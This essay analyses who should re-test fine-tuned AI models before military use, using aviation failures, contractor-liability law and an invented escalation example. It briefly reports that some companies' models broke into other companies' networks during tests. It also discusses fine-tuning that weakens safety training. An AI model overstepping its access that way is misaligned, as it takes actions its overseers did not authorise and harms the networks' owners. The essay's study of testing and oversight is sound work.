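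So the system testers relied on the supplier's tests, and the supplier relied on a specification that omitted the new flight path. The board accepted the engineers' reasons as technically valid but still found a definite risk in assuming that the unit's own tests, or its record on Ariane 4, had validated it for Ariane 5. A ground test by the supplier with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault, and the full simulation could have too.

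Having more people review the decision didn't help. Partners at several contractual levels had agreed to leave the value unprotected because they thought it had a large safety margin, but the board found no evidence that anyone had checked that margin against trajectory data.

The Ariane case is a close parallel when an integrator puts an unchanged AI model into a new system, as may have happened when other models replaced Claude in Maven. Testers need mission data to recreate the conditions of use, just as they needed Ariane's trajectory data. The board recommended putting trajectory data into the test requirements, stating every restriction on a component's use, and giving the partners "clear cut authority and responsibility". A contract for a customized model could include all three.

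The comparison is weaker for fine-tuning, because Ariane's software had hardly changed. Its fault was also much easier to reproduce. The same flight data caused the same failure in later simulations, whereas a language model might misread one report in a thousand, and a short test would probably miss that error. The board also had wreckage to examine and reported within seven weeks of the launch, but a bad intelligence summary may never lead to an investigation.

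### The 737 MAX: changes the regulator didn't hear about

The Ariane engineers seem to have made an honest mistake. Congressional investigators were much harsher about Boeing, whose 737 MAX crashed in 2018 and again in 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led a flight-control function called MCAS to push the nose down when it shouldn't have. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

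A U.S. House committee found that Boeing didn't share critical changes to MCAS with the FAA and was slow to provide a formal risk assessment, according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. Boeing also presented the software as a modification of an existing system. An earlier committee report, quoted by Good Morning America, said Boeing wanted to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training. FAA officials could therefore believe they had reviewed MCAS without having seen all the critical changes.

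KTVQ's *House panel blasts Boeing and FAA over fatal 737 Max crashes* reports that several Boeing engineers and test pilots raised concerns about the system, but the company never fixed the problems. Boeing was under pressure to compete with Airbus's A320neo, and JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure and "conflicted representation" among the five main factors in the House committee's report. The FAA let Boeing employees do some of its certification work, which critics considered a conflict of interest. FAA managers also sometimes overruled the agency's own experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020).

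The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, and its Republican members didn't endorse it. The committee's senior Republican, Sam Graves, said the investigation started from the conclusion that the system was broken, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures for deadly 737 Max plane*. This is a reason for some caution about the motives the report attributes to Boeing.

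A developer could avoid a re-test by describing a customized model as a routine update. An agency that evaluated the model in March might then believe it had evaluated the version its analysts were using in June. This is most tempting where the developer decides what counts as a substantial modification, as it does under California's SB 53.

There is no public evidence that an AI company has hidden a failed test of a military model, though, and a developer could give a misleading description without meaning to. Boeing's engineers knew what they had changed in MCAS, whereas a developer may not know what fine-tuning has changed until somebody measures it. The FAA could also refuse to certify an airplane, but classified AI models have no comparable outside regulator, so the Pentagon has to judge the product while also being the customer that wants it quickly.

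### Whether a supplier does better by not looking

The risk of lawsuits from injured people normally gives companies another reason to look for faults. But the government contractor defense, which comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), partly shields military suppliers from these lawsuits.

David Boyle, a Marine copilot, survived when his helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia in 1983, but he couldn't get out and drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outward, against the water pressure. By five votes to four, the Court held that a supplier isn't liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if:

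1. the government approved "reasonably precise specifications";
2. the equipment conformed to them; and
3. the supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government didn't.

Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that designing military equipment involves weighing safety against combat effectiveness, and that juries shouldn't second-guess the government's choice by holding its suppliers liable. He added the duty to warn because the defense would otherwise create "some incentive for the manufacturer to withhold knowledge of risks". A supplier might lose its contract by disclosing a risk, and without the duty it would face no penalty for staying silent.

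Critics can fairly say that a contractor can lose the defense under this condition for hiding a danger but not for failing to look for one. Suppose an integrator fine-tunes a model to specifications the Pentagon has approved. If it doesn't test the result, it knows of no danger to warn about and keeps the defense. If it tests and finds a fault, it keeps the defense only by reporting the fault, which may lose it the contract. Testing therefore does nothing to strengthen the defense, though it may let the integrator fix the fault before anyone gets hurt.

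Justice William Brennan made this objection in his dissent. He wrote that the defense would hold, however blatant the defect, "so long as the contractor missed it". The majority considered a stricter rule that would have required a supplier with more than a minimal part in the design to warn of the design's risks and point out alternatives it could reasonably have known about. Scalia rejected that rule partly because it would discourage suppliers from helping with the design.

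But the first two conditions limit how much a supplier gains by not looking. They are meant to ensure that a government officer, and not just the contractor, considered the feature in dispute. In Scalia's example, the government specifies an air conditioner's cooling capacity but leaves the construction to the manufacturer, which could still be liable for leaving out a safety feature. Nobody has considered many of the faults that re-testing is supposed to find, so a supplier that missed them might have no defense. Brennan worried that officials would approve detailed plans without understanding them, in which case the supplier might be protected anyway.

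The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) supports the narrower reading. An employee of a Fluor subcontractor had carried out a suicide bombing at an American base in Afghanistan, and a wounded soldier accused Fluor of failing to supervise the bomber as the Army required. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for a 6–3 majority, held that the 1988 decision protects a contractor only when the government directed it to do what the lawsuit challenges. He added that contractors would generally have no protection for stock equipment or for defects the specifications did not address.

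No court seems to have applied the defense to a language model, and one open question is what would count as a precise specification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) contrasts older weapon software, whose behavior engineers can in principle specify completely, with trained models, whose behavior in unfamiliar conditions they can't reliably predict. A contract can set a benchmark score, which resembles specifying an air conditioner's cooling capacity. An instruction to reduce refusals is closer to the hatch in *Boyle*, if the harm came from an answer the model would previously have refused.

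It's also unclear what counts as a supplier "knowing" about a danger. Research by Qi and colleagues shows that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, but a supplier who has read it still doesn't know whether that happened in a particular model. A court might accept a general warning or expect the supplier to have measured the damage. If an integrator sells the system and the developer keeps its test results confidential, the developer may know of a danger that the integrator doesn't.

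A model that runs in a developer's cloud might not count as equipment. The 1988 case was about buying equipment and the 2026 case was about services, and Thomas noted that the earlier decision didn't directly govern the later one. It is also unclear whether tacit government approval is enough, a question raised in National Law Review's *Supreme Court Refuses to Extend ‘Battlefield Preemption’ Defense*. If it is, a Pentagon evaluation that missed a fault might help the supplier argue that the government had accepted the model as it was. Congress could also widen or narrow the protection by statute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026).

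A supplier with a good defense may still have to go through a trial. Manfredi (2026), in *Supreme Court Holds That Denials Of Contractor “Immunity” Are Not Immediately Appealable*, explains that the Court ruled in February that contractors cannot immediately appeal the denial of a related defense, which covers those that follow the government's directions. The trial evidence could include records of what the supplier tested and what it decided not to test.

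A contract that required the supplier to re-test would remove much of the advantage of not looking for problems. A supplier that skipped the test would face the same accusation as Fluor, that it ignored an instruction. But an injured person would first have to find out that a customized model was involved, which might never happen in a classified program.

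## The arguments for each party, and for dividing the work

Contract drafters have to decide who should run a re-test before they can require one. The developer, the integrator and the government customer each have an advantage the others usually lack, but each also has serious weaknesses as a tester. They could also split the work. A hypothetical example helps to compare these options, because a party that seems well placed to test in general may still miss a particular fault.

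### A model that starts to recommend escalation

Suppose an integrator installs an open-weight model on a secret network and, in March, fine-tunes it on twenty years of intelligence reports about military crises. From May, analysts will use it to draft options for commanders, such as opening talks, moving ships closer or striking a radar site. The fine-tuning reduces refusals, as the integrator wanted, but also unintentionally makes the model recommend escalation more often.

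A tester who gave both versions the same 1,000 crisis scenarios might get these results:

| Invented results | Base model | Customized model |
|---|---|---|
| **Scenarios refused** | 300 | 50 |
| **Scenarios answered** | 700 | 950 |
| **Answers recommending escalation** | 140 | 285 |
| **Escalation as a share of answers** | 20% | 30% |

The advice has changed less than the rough doubling in escalatory answers suggests. Suppose the customized model answers all 700 scenarios that the base model answered, and recommends escalation in 210 of them. Then 70 of the 145 extra recommendations come from changed advice, and the other 75 come from scenarios the base model refused. A tester who counted only refusals would miss both kinds of extra recommendation and report an improvement.

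The higher rate doesn't prove that the customized model is worse, since the base model may have been too cautious. To judge which model is better, testers would need to know what experienced officers recommend in the same scenarios.

Some evidence suggests that models differ in this way. Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI*, describes a benchmark that his employer, Scale AI, built with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Leading language models often favored escalation and recommended it more readily for the United States or Britain than for China, Russia or India. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) placed models in simulated crises and found worrying biases in how they chose targets. These biases varied from model to model. Both projects tested off-the-shelf models, so they don't show what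 fine-tuning on intelligence reports would do.

### The developer

The argument for the developer goes as follows:

1. A good re-test needs the model's weights, the original tests and the expertise of the people who trained the model.
2. The developer has all three, and usually nobody else does.
3. When the developer finds a fault, it can correct it for all its customers.
4. Therefore the developer should re-test customized versions of its models.

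*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) comes close to this position. It gives AI developers the "primary responsibility" for evaluating their systems, on the grounds that they know the most about what they build and have the most control over it. In a related argument, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) expect in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that laws will need to make the original developer reduce the risks from other people's modifications, for example by limiting which modifications customers can make.

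Self-assessment is also the usual legal arrangement. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 90 of the 136 provisions it examined rely on self-assessment and 30 allow an independent third party, with some offering a choice. Companies and regulators are therefore familiar with self-assessment, but its wide use isn't evidence that it works.

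The second premise is weak for open-weight models, since anyone can download the weights. The developer also can't anticipate every modification, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, and on a classified network it may not learn how people use the result. Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei whether the military had used his company's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the 2026 war. According to The Intercept, he said he didn't know. (Public evidence doesn't show that an AI model caused the strike on the school in Minab, as Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) points out.)

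Developers can reply that some of their staff have clearances and that they can send their tests into a classified facility. That would be enough to test the model, but to test the system's use they would also need the agency to share its documents and scenarios.

Heidy Khlaaf raises a more basic objection, that a company has a conflict of interest when it reports on the risks of its own products. She told The Intercept that independent assessment would serve the public better, and that letting AI companies decide which life-and-death risks are acceptable is a "subversion of democratic processes."

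The second part of her objection would apply even to an honest company. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that nobody can pass or fail a system without first deciding how much risk is tolerable. They cite Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, technologists should only measure the risk, and society's decision-makers should set the limit.

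Engineers in other fields work to explicit numerical limits on failure. At one standard safety level, for instance, a protective function may fail at most once in every 100 times it is needed. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI companies both choose their own limits and judge whether they have met them. They also object that proposed safety frameworks for frontier models contain goals such as avoiding "large-scale catastrophe" without any numerical limit. Corporate secrecy and military classification make it hard for anyone else to check the companies' judgments.

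In the example, the developer might accurately measure the 30 percent escalation rate but would have no particular authority to decide that the armed forces should accept it.

The best reply is to let the developer run the tests but not decide whether the model passes. The agency could set the limit before the test, choose some of the questions and keep them secret, and rerun a sample of the tests itself. This answers much of the objection, though a developer could still neglect risks that the agency hadn't thought to ask about. Khlaaf also doubts that these companies are fit to help build safeguards, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other companies' networks during tests. The incidents are a good reason to doubt the companies' control over their tests but a weaker reason to doubt their honesty, since Khlaaf relied partly on the companies' own disclosures.

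If the developer had sole responsibility in the example, it would probably notice the fall in refusals, because its standard tests measure them. It would notice the escalation only if it had crisis scenarios to test with and the integrator gave it the customized version. Even then, it couldn't recall published weights. It would do much better with a closed model it had fine-tuned itself, because it could find the change before delivery and withhold that version.

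### The integrator

The integrator often makes the last change before delivery, so its test covers the version that users will get. The integrator also knows the workflow and can fix many of the problems it finds. It should do the re-test if that job belongs to whoever makes the last important change.

Few people argue outright that integrators should do the re-testing. Williams and colleagues consider requiring those who modify a model to test it for new dangerous capabilities, but would limit this requirement to cases where the modifiers can raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Callahan mainly describes how the military should test and does not assign the whole job to integrators, but his article shows what a capable integrator could contribute.

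He proposes benchmarks for particular missions, and "red teams" that try to trick a system into violating the law of armed conflict. In one example, a model recommends striking a command post in a building near a school. Testers would check whether it also suggests a smaller bomb, a different angle of attack or a method without explosives, and whether it advises against the strike when the expected harm to civilians is excessive. In another, the system has to distinguish civilians from fighters who drive the same kind of pickup truck. A general safety test probably wouldn't include either case.

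An integrator may not know enough about the underlying model to re-test it well. Williams and colleagues warn that those who modify a model may be unable to find the risks they have created if they lack access to the original model or information about it. An integrator that builds logistics software is also unlikely to employ anyone who can judge whether an answer about pathogens is dangerous. The developer could supply some of the missing knowledge, and the integrator could hire specialists for the rest. But integrators range from large contractors to small startups, and some couldn't afford specialists for every version.

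The integrator profits from deployment too, so Khlaaf's objection also applies to it. Scale AI has developed tests for the Pentagon and sold it a customized model. The agency could reduce the conflict by paying the final installment only after the system passes a test with questions that the integrator hasn't seen. The integrator would then have a reason to look for faults early, while it can still fix them cheaply.

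The integrator is also not always the last to change the model, since the agency may modify it after delivery. Callahan himself calls a single test before deployment "dangerously insufficient", but an integrator can keep testing after delivery only if the agency pays for it and shares data from the field.

In the example, the integrator is the party most likely to catch the problem before anyone relies on the model. It has both versions in April and could run the 1,000 scenarios on each. It could also withhold the system. But the contract presumably rewards it for reducing refusals, so it might run only a refusal test and treat the result as a success. If it found the escalation, it would have to report a fault in its own work a month before the deadline.

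### The government customer

The argument for government testing depends more on law than on technical skill:

1. The law of armed conflict binds states, and a state can't pass its obligations to a supplier.
2. Whether a system complies depends partly on where and how the military uses it, which only the military can fully see.
3. A state that can't check its suppliers' claims can't know whether it is meeting its obligations.
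4. Therefore the state must test customized systems itself or supervise someone who does.

Bruun and Goussac (2026), of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, hold roughly this view. In *Collaboration without over-reliance*, they argue that states need an independent way to verify what suppliers tell them. They found that the websites and recruitment pages of companies including Palantir, Anduril and Anthropic hardly mention humanitarian law. This is only modest evidence that the companies lack expertise, because a company can employ lawyers without advertising it. But the argument doesn't depend on this evidence, because even a supplier with excellent lawyers wouldn't know every circumstance in which a commander might use its product.

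A former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency says in The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI* that the government's "primary duty" is to ensure rigorous evaluation before troops receive a tool. Khlaaf similarly objects to letting companies decide what safeguards a military model has, and told The Intercept that these decisions are "ultimately state obligations".

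#### What a weapons review requires

The most specific legal duty is in Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. When a member state studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare", it must determine whether international law would prohibit using it in some or all circumstances. The United States has never ratified the protocol, but Callahan notes that long-standing American policy requires legal reviews of new systems anyway.

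In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) explain why this duty is hard to apply to AI. The treaty doesn't define "new", and developers change AI models far more often than manufacturers change a missile. Nor does it define "weapon, means or method of warfare", so it's unclear whether the term covers a program that only advises people. A fine-tuned version of a model that has already passed review might therefore need another review, or the model might not have needed review at all.

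Where a review applies, the lawyers need evidence of how the current version behaves, and the developer's ordinary safety tests are unlikely to provide enough. *ARMOR 2025* found that existing safety benchmarks don't cover the rules for lawful military operations, and that 21 language models differed substantially in how well they followed military doctrine. If an integrator changes a model after its review, someone has to repeat the tests before the lawyers can say whether their earlier conclusion still holds.

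A legal review might still miss the fault in the example. The law of armed conflict mainly governs how forces fight, and much less whether a government should escalate a crisis. Moving ships closer to another country's coast may be lawful but unwise. A model that recommended this more often could pass the review, so the agency also needs to test whether the advice is sound.

#### Staff, speed and dependence on suppliers

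It is less clear that the Pentagon can do this work. Retired general Jack Shanahan said it "is not well postured yet" to test AI, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. He said the military is used to upgrades every couple of years, while AI updates may come within hours or days. He also warned that competition with China could lead officials to cut testing short. The cuts to the Pentagon's testing-oversight office have presumably worsened the staff shortage.

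Shanahan suggested training AI testers within military units, perhaps with a special patch like the ones for graduates of elite weapons courses. These testers would know the mission and could react quickly when a model changed during a war. But they would need a ready-made test, because a unit in combat could hardly write 1,000 crisis scenarios or find the base model for comparison.

Britain is trying a more centralized approach. In November 2025 its defense ministry began piloting the AI Model Arena, a platform it developed with the British company Advai. According to Goussac and Boulanin, the platform lets officials compare models on the ministry's own benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. If such a platform kept old model versions and their results, each comparison after an update should cost much less than the first.

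Officials would still depend on suppliers for the base model, the original results and notice of changes. Bruun and Goussac propose using contracts to require suppliers to disclose information relevant to humanitarian law. Government testing of a closed model therefore depends partly on the developer's cooperation, even if no company employee takes part.

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2024) suggests a more radical way to reduce that dependence, concluding that it may be necessary to separate military AI from commercial general-purpose models altogether. Its main concerns are that adversaries could exploit personal data in commercial models and that these models give attackers new ways into military systems. A government that commissioned its own model could also demand the weights and every test result. But it would pay far more, might get a less capable model, and would still have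 to re-test after every round of fine-tuning.

Government testing doesn't fully answer Khlaaf's objection to self-assessment either. An agency that needs a working system by a deadline has its own reasons to accept a doubtful result. But the agency at least answers to Congress, which can ask for the results even when the public can't see them.

In the example, the agency could catch the escalation in April if it had the base model and its acceptance test included crisis scenarios. Otherwise it would probably take months to notice. An analyst who received ten recommendations a month would see about three escalatory ones instead of two, and she wouldn't know the number had risen because she had never used the base model. Someone would have to examine logs from many units to find the pattern. But once the agency knew, it could stop using the model the same day without asking either company.

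### Dividing the work by layer

No party is well placed to do all of the testing. One solution is for the developer to test the model, the integrator to test the assembled system, and the agency to test the system in operational use. Because a fault can go undetected if none of these tests covers it, one government official would have to sign off on the system as a whole.

Several writers support parts of this plan. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* also divides the work, and notes that companies that build applications may have usage data that others lack. In The Cipher Brief article, the former intelligence official wants developers and the Pentagon to write the test framework together. He wants the Pentagon to approve models for particular uses and never to certify one as "safe for government" in general.

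In Defense One's *Military AI needs guardrails*, Mieke Eoyang, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, argues that policymakers and AI companies should work together to adapt safeguards to military use. She writes that a rule against discussing how to kill people makes little sense for an army, but that removing all safeguards without replacing them could have severe consequences. One of her examples is a disgruntled service member who asks for a plan to get around security and sell classified data. The military wants the model to refuse this request, and perhaps to alert someone.

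A single official who signs off on each system is harder to find in practice. According to Goussac and Boulanin, each major part of Britain's defense ministry has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, whose duties include making sure that part has the right processes for using AI responsibly, but they don't describe these officers as approving each system. A signing official would need that narrower duty of approval and the power to refuse. Naming one person would also avoid the volunteer's dilemma, because that person couldn't assume someone else was responsible.

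For the invented model, the work might be divided like this:

| When | Who tests | What the test should show | Who could stop the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **January, before release** | Developer | The base model recommends escalation in 20 percent of its answers | Developer |
| **April, before delivery** | Integrator | On the same scenarios, the customized model's rate is 30 percent | Integrator or signing official |
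| **From May, in trials and use** | Agency | Whether analysts question escalatory advice or simply pass it on | Commander or signing official |

This arrangement should catch the problem in April, and the agency's trial would show how much the problem matters. But the arrangement works only if someone is responsible for testing the crisis scenarios. Otherwise, the developer might regard crisis advice as a military matter, the integrator might consider it part of the model's basic behavior, and the agency might test only whether analysts find the drafts useful. All three could then complete their own work properly without measuring the escalation rate.

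Some faults appear only when people use the software. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, built a program that beat a human pilot in simulated dogfights. When it flew a real plane with a test pilot on board for safety, it stopped performing as it had in the simulator. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the pilots switched it off because of the same unusual maneuvers that had excited the researchers. He recommends involving operators from the start of development. For the invented model, that would mean having analysts read some of its answers in April, before the integrator had finished.

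An official's signature provides little assurance if the official can't see what the others did. Fudan University's analysis recommends that the military keep five kinds of records for high-risk uses: the model version and safety settings, the sources and dates of the input data, the answers with their confidence scores, the human reviews, and the commander's authorization with the legal review. These records are meant mainly for investigations after something has gone wrong. Before signing, an official could ask for the model version and safety settings, along with the test results for that exact version. During a trial, the official could also ask for a sample of the other records.

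The parties will also disagree about which changes require a new test. An integrator might call further training on recent reports routine maintenance, while the agency considers the result a new model. Goussac and Boulanin warn that frequent small updates can fragment accountability unless it is clear who is responsible at each step. The official could settle these disputes by requiring at least a short comparison after every change. In the example, even 100 of the crisis scenarios might be enough to raise suspicion, though a ten-percentage-point difference in a sample that small could easily be due to chance.

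This would be excessive for some software. Wallin worries about the Pentagon "getting bogged down in process" by treating a personnel system like a weapon. The official could exempt low-risk uses from longer tests, but would have to check that nobody later connected the same model to something more dangerous.

### Bringing in independent testers

An outside tester, who neither built the model nor needs to field it, could run some or all of these tests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives three reasons to involve third parties in testing commercial models. Thousands of people are willing to take part, they come from more varied backgrounds than a company's staff, and they have no commercial or contractual ties to the developer.

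The first two advantages mostly disappear on a classified network, because few outsiders could get access. The third remains only if the agency chooses the tester carefully. A contractor that sells military models shouldn't count as independent when it tests a competitor's product, let alone its own. A tester that gets most of its income from the Pentagon is independent of the developer, but perhaps not of the Pentagon when it wants a model quickly.

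Outside testers also need cooperation from the companies they examine. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form. Many rigorous audits require more than sending prompts and reading the answers. Researchers may also lose their access or face legal threats for probing a model, so some have called for a "safe harbor", a legal protection for people who test in good faith. In military work, the agency could write access and protection for testers into its contract with the supplier.

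Confidentiality makes outside testing harder, but other sectors that handle confidential information still do some of it. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates expects financial institutions to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. This review is much narrower than checking a model's advice in a crisis, and bank records are less sensitive than war plans.

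Researchers without clearances could do much of the preparation for a military test in public. They could write crisis scenarios, run them on the base model and publish the method, as *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* proposes for audits by regulators, developers and defense organizations. A small cleared team could then run the same scenarios on the customized version, along with secret ones that the integrator couldn't have trained on.

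In the example, that team could find the higher escalation rate in April, and it wouldn't lose a bonus or miss a deadline by reporting it. The team couldn't stop the model by itself, so the agency would have to give it that power or require the signing official to answer its report in writing before the model goes into use.
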